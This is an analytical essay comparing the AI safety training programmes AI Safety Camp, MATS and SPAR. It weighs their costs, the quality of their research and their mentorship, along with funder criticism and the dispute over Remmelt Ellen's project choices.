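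MATS is better placed than AISC to find out how much it changes what participants go on to do. According to *MATS fellow selection*, about 63 people were on its waiting list for summer 2026. MATS could follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them with those who narrowly got one, which would show much more than another alumni survey. AISC could do something similar with applicants whom leads interviewed and rejected. Neither programme appears to have published such a comparison.

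### People who did both

Some people attend both programmes, so both can claim credit for them. Jacques Thibodeau left his job, spent four months learning and working on an AISC project, and began spending time with EleutherAI because his mentors did. He then attended MATS, and by January 2024 he was living on a research grant. He said he got his start in alignment through AISC.

Credit in Hobbhahn's case is harder to divide between the two programmes. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", while AISC lists two Apollo founders among its alumni. He has said that AISC influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety but mattered less to him than MATS. Leap Labs, another start-up, also appears on both programmes' lists, so adding the two records together would count the same successes twice.

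Such overlaps are probably uncommon. Among the 647 fellowship alumni, nine had gone directly between AISC and MATS, compared with 13 between MATS and SPAR. Some go from MATS to AISC. MATS's examples of what its alumni were doing in 2024 included one who was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp.

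## Whether a low bar weakens the research

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the main evaluator of AISC for LTFF and SFF, according to Ellen's comments under AI Safety Camp's December 2023 appeal. In early 2024, Habryka explained on LessWrong why he had recommended that LTFF turn the camp down. He had evaluated an upcoming online edition, which he thought was the 2023 one. Because the camp was starting to depend on its project leads, he judged it mainly by them and their teams, and almost none of them excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were very few.

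Habryka still thought LTFF's grants to earlier camps had been good. But the new leads seemed to him much weaker than their predecessors, so he wouldn't rely on the camp's past record. He thought Holton and Yagudin had relied on it.

Two former participants were less critical. Bushnaq glanced at the 9th edition's projects and thought they looked no worse than those in his own edition. This surprised him because established mentors had proposed those earlier projects. Hobbhahn thought AISC's projects were worse than MATS's, but he attributed this to the participants being more junior and saw the camp as closer to an early educational programme.

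None of the three had graded finished work. Kwa came closest, by comparing one team's write-up with a post of his own. The team had studied "soft optimisation", which means building AI that stops short of pursuing its goal to the extreme. Kwa thought the team's work was slightly less substantial and slightly worse than his post, which had taken nine person-weeks and which he didn't consider quite good enough to publish. He assumed the team had spent 24 person-weeks. A team member put it at 12 to 15, and said they were beginners who had spent much of that time learning. Four people working 10 hours a week for 12 weeks would put in the equivalent of 12 full-time weeks, so the team member's estimate is plausible. By that count the team did a little less than Kwa in perhaps 50% more time, which seems respectable. But this is only one project, and Holton and Yagudin left research quality for a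 later study because they thought it too difficult to judge.

### Linsefors's case for trying everything

Linsefors described her policy as "lets try everything". In the discussion under the closure warning from her and Remmelt Ellen, she wrote that she had moved around a lot within AI safety, changed her mind many times and started more projects than she finished, which had left her very unsure which approach was right. She filtered hard only for the theory of impact, which she discussed with every lead in her stream.

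This answers only part of Habryka's criticism. If nobody knows which research direction will work, that is a good reason to fund many, but Habryka was also unimpressed by the people. A weak researcher with an unusual idea may not find out whether it is good. Through conversations with leads, Linsefors would have caught those who had never thought seriously about AI risk, but perhaps not those who had but still couldn't run a project.

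She responded to the worry about wasting participants' time by saying that they are adults. Leads had to describe their projects in enough detail for applicants to decide whether to join. She took seriously the one participant who told her they regretted taking part, but she regularly met others who said the camp had been useful. However, newcomers may not be able to tell a promising plan from a hopeless one, since learning to do so is much of the reason for joining.

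A donor can accept many failed projects at AISC's prices. The 10th edition cost about $5,900 per project. If only one in ten was worth doing, each good project cost about $59,000, even assuming the other nine taught nobody anything. That is only a little more than LTFF's average of $53,000 a year for one person building skills. However, a grantmaker who could identify the good projects in advance would do better to fund only those, as Habryka considered doing. The case for funding them all therefore depends on how well anyone can predict which unknown researchers will do good work, and nobody seems to have checked Habryka's picks against what the teams later produced.

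The camp was also lenient partly because of limited staffing. In their December 2023 appeal, the organisers said they had wanted to question potential leads more closely but couldn't do as much as they wanted because they were volunteers. For the 2026 edition, the camp's criteria included the lead's skill and commitment, and it would reject a project that seemed likely to advance AI capabilities more than AI safety.

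AI Safety Camp planned to go further for its 12th edition by examining research assumptions more closely, which it hoped would also help participants develop better research intuitions. For example, if a lead wants to detect deception by monitoring a model's internal activity, an organiser could ask why deception should leave a recognisable trace there, and how the team would notice if it didn't. Such questions would screen out some weak projects without requiring the organisers to favour one direction over another, so Linsefors could presumably support them. The organisers do not seem to have published how they carried out the plan.

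### The dispute over Ellen's judgement

Some doubts about quality were about Ellen himself. He believes there are fundamental limits to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that nobody could keep it safe in the long run. He had been sharing the writing of Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer who argues the same. Part of Landry's argument is, roughly, that self-sustaining machines would gradually reshape the world to suit their hardware, and that no control system could prevent this forever.

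Kwa was 90% sure that Landry's work was "obvious crankery". He cited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who had said that the entire scientific community would probably agree, and he pointed to a post that had scored −46 in readers' votes. He worried that Ellen could not tell good research from bad. He thought this mattered because some AISC projects were about Landry's ideas, and because useful directions in conceptual work are hard to choose without experiments as a guide. He later said that he did not mean to attack Ellen's character, and that Ellen might have contributed substantially to the camp's success.

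Ellen replied that many negative comments are a poor test of an argument, because the argument might be hard to convey, or readers might dislike its conclusion or have spent little time on it. He noted that SFF had given Landry $170,000, and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument with him. He apologised for sharing some of the posts, which he said were not polished enough and did not guide readers through the reasoning. But he did not withdraw the argument, and said that a clearer summary he wrote later had received 47 upvotes.

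Ellen is right that a low score does not refute anyone, but a grant and a long conversation do not show that Landry is correct either. Kwa said he did not understand Ellen's defence of the argument, and that his low opinion of Landry's work put him off reading more. The exchange therefore settled very little about Landry. AISC donors have more reason to care about which projects Ellen accepts.

By the 9th edition, Ellen and Linsefors each chose projects for their own stream, and most were in hers. She welcomed efforts to slow AI down, which would give safety research more time, as long as they had no large side effects. Bushnaq recalled that the camp had been fantastic in his edition even though Ellen was posting "cranky technical stuff" then too. Ellen's stream has grown from 4 of the 29 projects that opened for applications in the 9th edition to about a third of those accepted for the 11th.

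A 2021 participant worried less about Landry than about this stream. Three of its four projects in the 9th edition involved communication, politics or advocacy, and the participant feared that these would make people in AI safety look careless or uninformed. Another worry was that newcomers might not realise how unusual the stream's views were in the field. The participant would rather have seen a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies using their data than an attempt to start an "underground coalition". They still thought AISC was probably good overall.

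Ellen answered that he had scoped each project carefully. For example, one supported creative professionals in bringing lawsuits under existing law, and another assessed possible campaigns to persuade Congress but did not carry them out. He considered the second borderline and approved it on condition that its lead recruit people with policy communication experience, which the lead did. This is at least some evidence that he does not accept every project that fits his views. He also asked for projects that are well scoped and considerate of other communities' concerns about AI in *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*.

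### Ellen's explanation for Open Philanthropy

Habryka gave one funder's reasons in his comment, but for Open Philanthropy there is only Ellen's explanation, in a 2024 comment on the camp's December 2023 appeal. He thought AISC did not fit the funder's grant programmes, which supported individuals early in their careers, university courses, and programmes that select "highly talented" young people. He said Open Philanthropy had not approached the camp about a special grant either. He had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked to get funding, and said that he and Linsefors were not prepared to do that. He had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting leading AI companies. He stood by the criticism, but admitted it was "quite in your face" and could imagine that the staff had not liked it.

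If this is right, the lack of funding is weak evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy had judged the camp's research poor. Ellen said AISC's only application was the brief request to replace the FTX money, though Linsefors was then working on another. Open Philanthropy later gave $200,000 to a policy proposals project that began in the 8th edition, according to AI Safety Camp's appeal for the 11th.

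### Is the field short of mentors or newcomers?

How much this matters depends partly on what AI safety needs more of. Kidd argued in early 2024, in the comments under Holton and Yagudin's assessment, that the main constraint on producing researchers was training and mentorship, more than money. Researchers take a long time to train, many drop out, and much of what they need to learn is hard to write down, so they have to learn it by working with someone experienced. This is why MATS concentrates on helping people develop faster.

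Kidd described a pipeline in which people first come to understand the problem, then become able to work on it and attract funding or a job. He thought funders should judge each programme by how well it does its part, and give the most money to the stage that limits the others. For example, if introductory courses prepare 1,000 people a year for supervised research but mentors can take only 200, finding 50 more mentors could achieve much more than preparing another 500 people. Kidd put AISC and MATS at the same stage, helping people who already understand the problem become able to work on it. He wanted funders to compare the two on cost, how much they sped people up, and how much of their mentors' time they used.

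Linsefors replied that she disliked this model and every other funnel she had seen, because careers are not that linear. Some people attend AISC more than once, and one person who had led a project the previous year was now a team member on someone else's. She didn't see this as a step backwards, since the person was lending their expertise to a project that could use it. Established academics and software engineers also joined while keeping their jobs. She accepted Kidd's account of what MATS fellows would otherwise be doing, but said it was wrong for AISC's participants.

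Kidd's model seems useful for deciding where the next grant should go, because mentors can be scarce even if people move back and forth. Linsefors's objection matters more for evaluating AISC. A professor who spends 10 hours a week on a camp project and keeps her university job would count as a failure if AISC were judged by how many participants move on to MATS.

Linsefors and Kidd disagreed less about funding. Linsefors wasn't sure that mentorship was the main constraint, but said that if it was, both programmes deserved more money. She called the programmes complementary, and Kidd likewise wrote of programmes serving different parts of the pipeline. Another former participant thought the camp's main benefit had been a "hero licence", meaning encouragement to believe they were allowed to try. This participant argued that rejection does the most harm to the people who most need this encouragement,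 so some programme should accept most people who are seriously interested.

### Learning to lead by leading

AISC may also ease the shortage of mentors by giving future mentors some practice. In the same comment, Kidd wrote that the field's capacity depends largely on research leads who can define and run useful projects. He said some MATS alumni credited AISC with helping them become leads, and compared this to postdocs who supervise students on the way to becoming professors. He thought Holton and Yagudin were wrong to leave this effect out of their assessment, and Holton agreed that it deserved a follow-up.

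An AI Safety Camp lead has to turn an idea into a plan, defend it to an organiser, choose a team and keep that team going for three months. The camp's 10th edition drew about a dozen applications per project, so most leads had several applicants to choose from. Because a completed camp counts as research experience, someone can join a team one year and lead one the next. MATS fellows get much better supervision, but they do not normally recruit and run a team.

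Linsefors said that several leads from the previous edition had told her it helped them develop in this way. She also admitted that having leads learn on the job alongside everyone else can create problems. A lead's time may matter as much as their seniority. When Steiner interviewed people from earlier editions, he was surprised by how little the mentors had mattered unless they put in a lot of hours, which most had not. But a lead who puts in the hours can still teach people bad habits. Nobody seems to have counted how many former AISC leads now supervise researchers elsewhere.

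### What employers said in late 2025

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. He concluded that AI safety organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so employers hire people who need very little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Some large organisations were exceptions, because they had room for more people but could not get the positions approved. Teichman was summarising his impressions, mostly of technical work. MATS has an interest in showing that mentorship is scarce, although reporting a surplus of junior researchers is not good publicity for a programme that trains them.

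AI is making this worse for juniors. According to Teichman, experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they can see when the code the tools write is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that someone has to rewrite later. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected to place more value on strategic judgement, managing AI systems and "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do first. Those estimates are a year old, and AI has improved quickly since.

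In December 2024, AISC's organisers named salaries and management as constraints. Teichman's interviewees put more weight on supervision, which extra salaries alone would not provide. By May 2025, Kidd also named founders, grantmakers and people who build up the field, and hoped that AI safety could become a "much broader church". If any of these accounts is right, another junior researcher is worth less than Holton and Yagudin assumed when they made new researchers their main measure of AISC's success.

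The interviews are more encouraging about project leads. Leads choose a question and plan the work, which are the skills employers expected to need. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who create entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. AISC is unusually willing to let unknown people try this, but it is unclear whether they develop good taste without an experienced researcher to learn from. Team members have a further disadvantage. Employers told Teichman that they relied heavily on references from researchers they already trusted, and they may never have heard of the AISC lead who provides one.

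### SPAR's experienced mentors

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, shows that a remote, part-time programme can have more experienced supervisors than AISC. The nonprofit Kairos runs it twice a year. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, according to SPAR's front page. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS graduate. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows must propose projects close to their existing research, and undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional cases. AISC accepts one year of a PhD or participation in a previous AISC as enough experience. The two standards overlap, but SPAR's is clearly higher.

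SPAR has found enough mentors to run a large program. For spring 2026, it offered more than 130 projects, which it called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR* gives more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors per round. Mentors supervise for 2 to 10 hours a week, so if each had three mentees, each mentee would get between 40 minutes and a little over three hours. MATS promises at least one hour.

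Kairos does not seem to have published SPAR's cost per mentee, but the program does not pay for housing, and each project can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research expenses. If all 130 projects received the maximum, the grants would total $3.9 million, or just under $10,000 per mentee. That excludes staff costs, but it is about a quarter of the $40,800 MATS spends on an additional fellow, and most projects presumably need much less.

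Linsefors said that after MATS took the best-known mentors, dozens of capable people would still be happy to mentor. SPAR's size suggests that she was right. It also weakens the case for inexperienced leads, since a cheap remote programme evidently doesn't have to rely on them. But SPAR is harder to get into, accepting about one in five of its more than 2,000 applicants per round, compared with a little over a third for AISC's 10th edition. It does take some beginners, and it encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. A newcomer who mainly wants supervision should probably try SPAR first. Someone with her own project idea and only one year of a PhD would probably not qualify as a SPAR mentor, but could lead the project at AISC.
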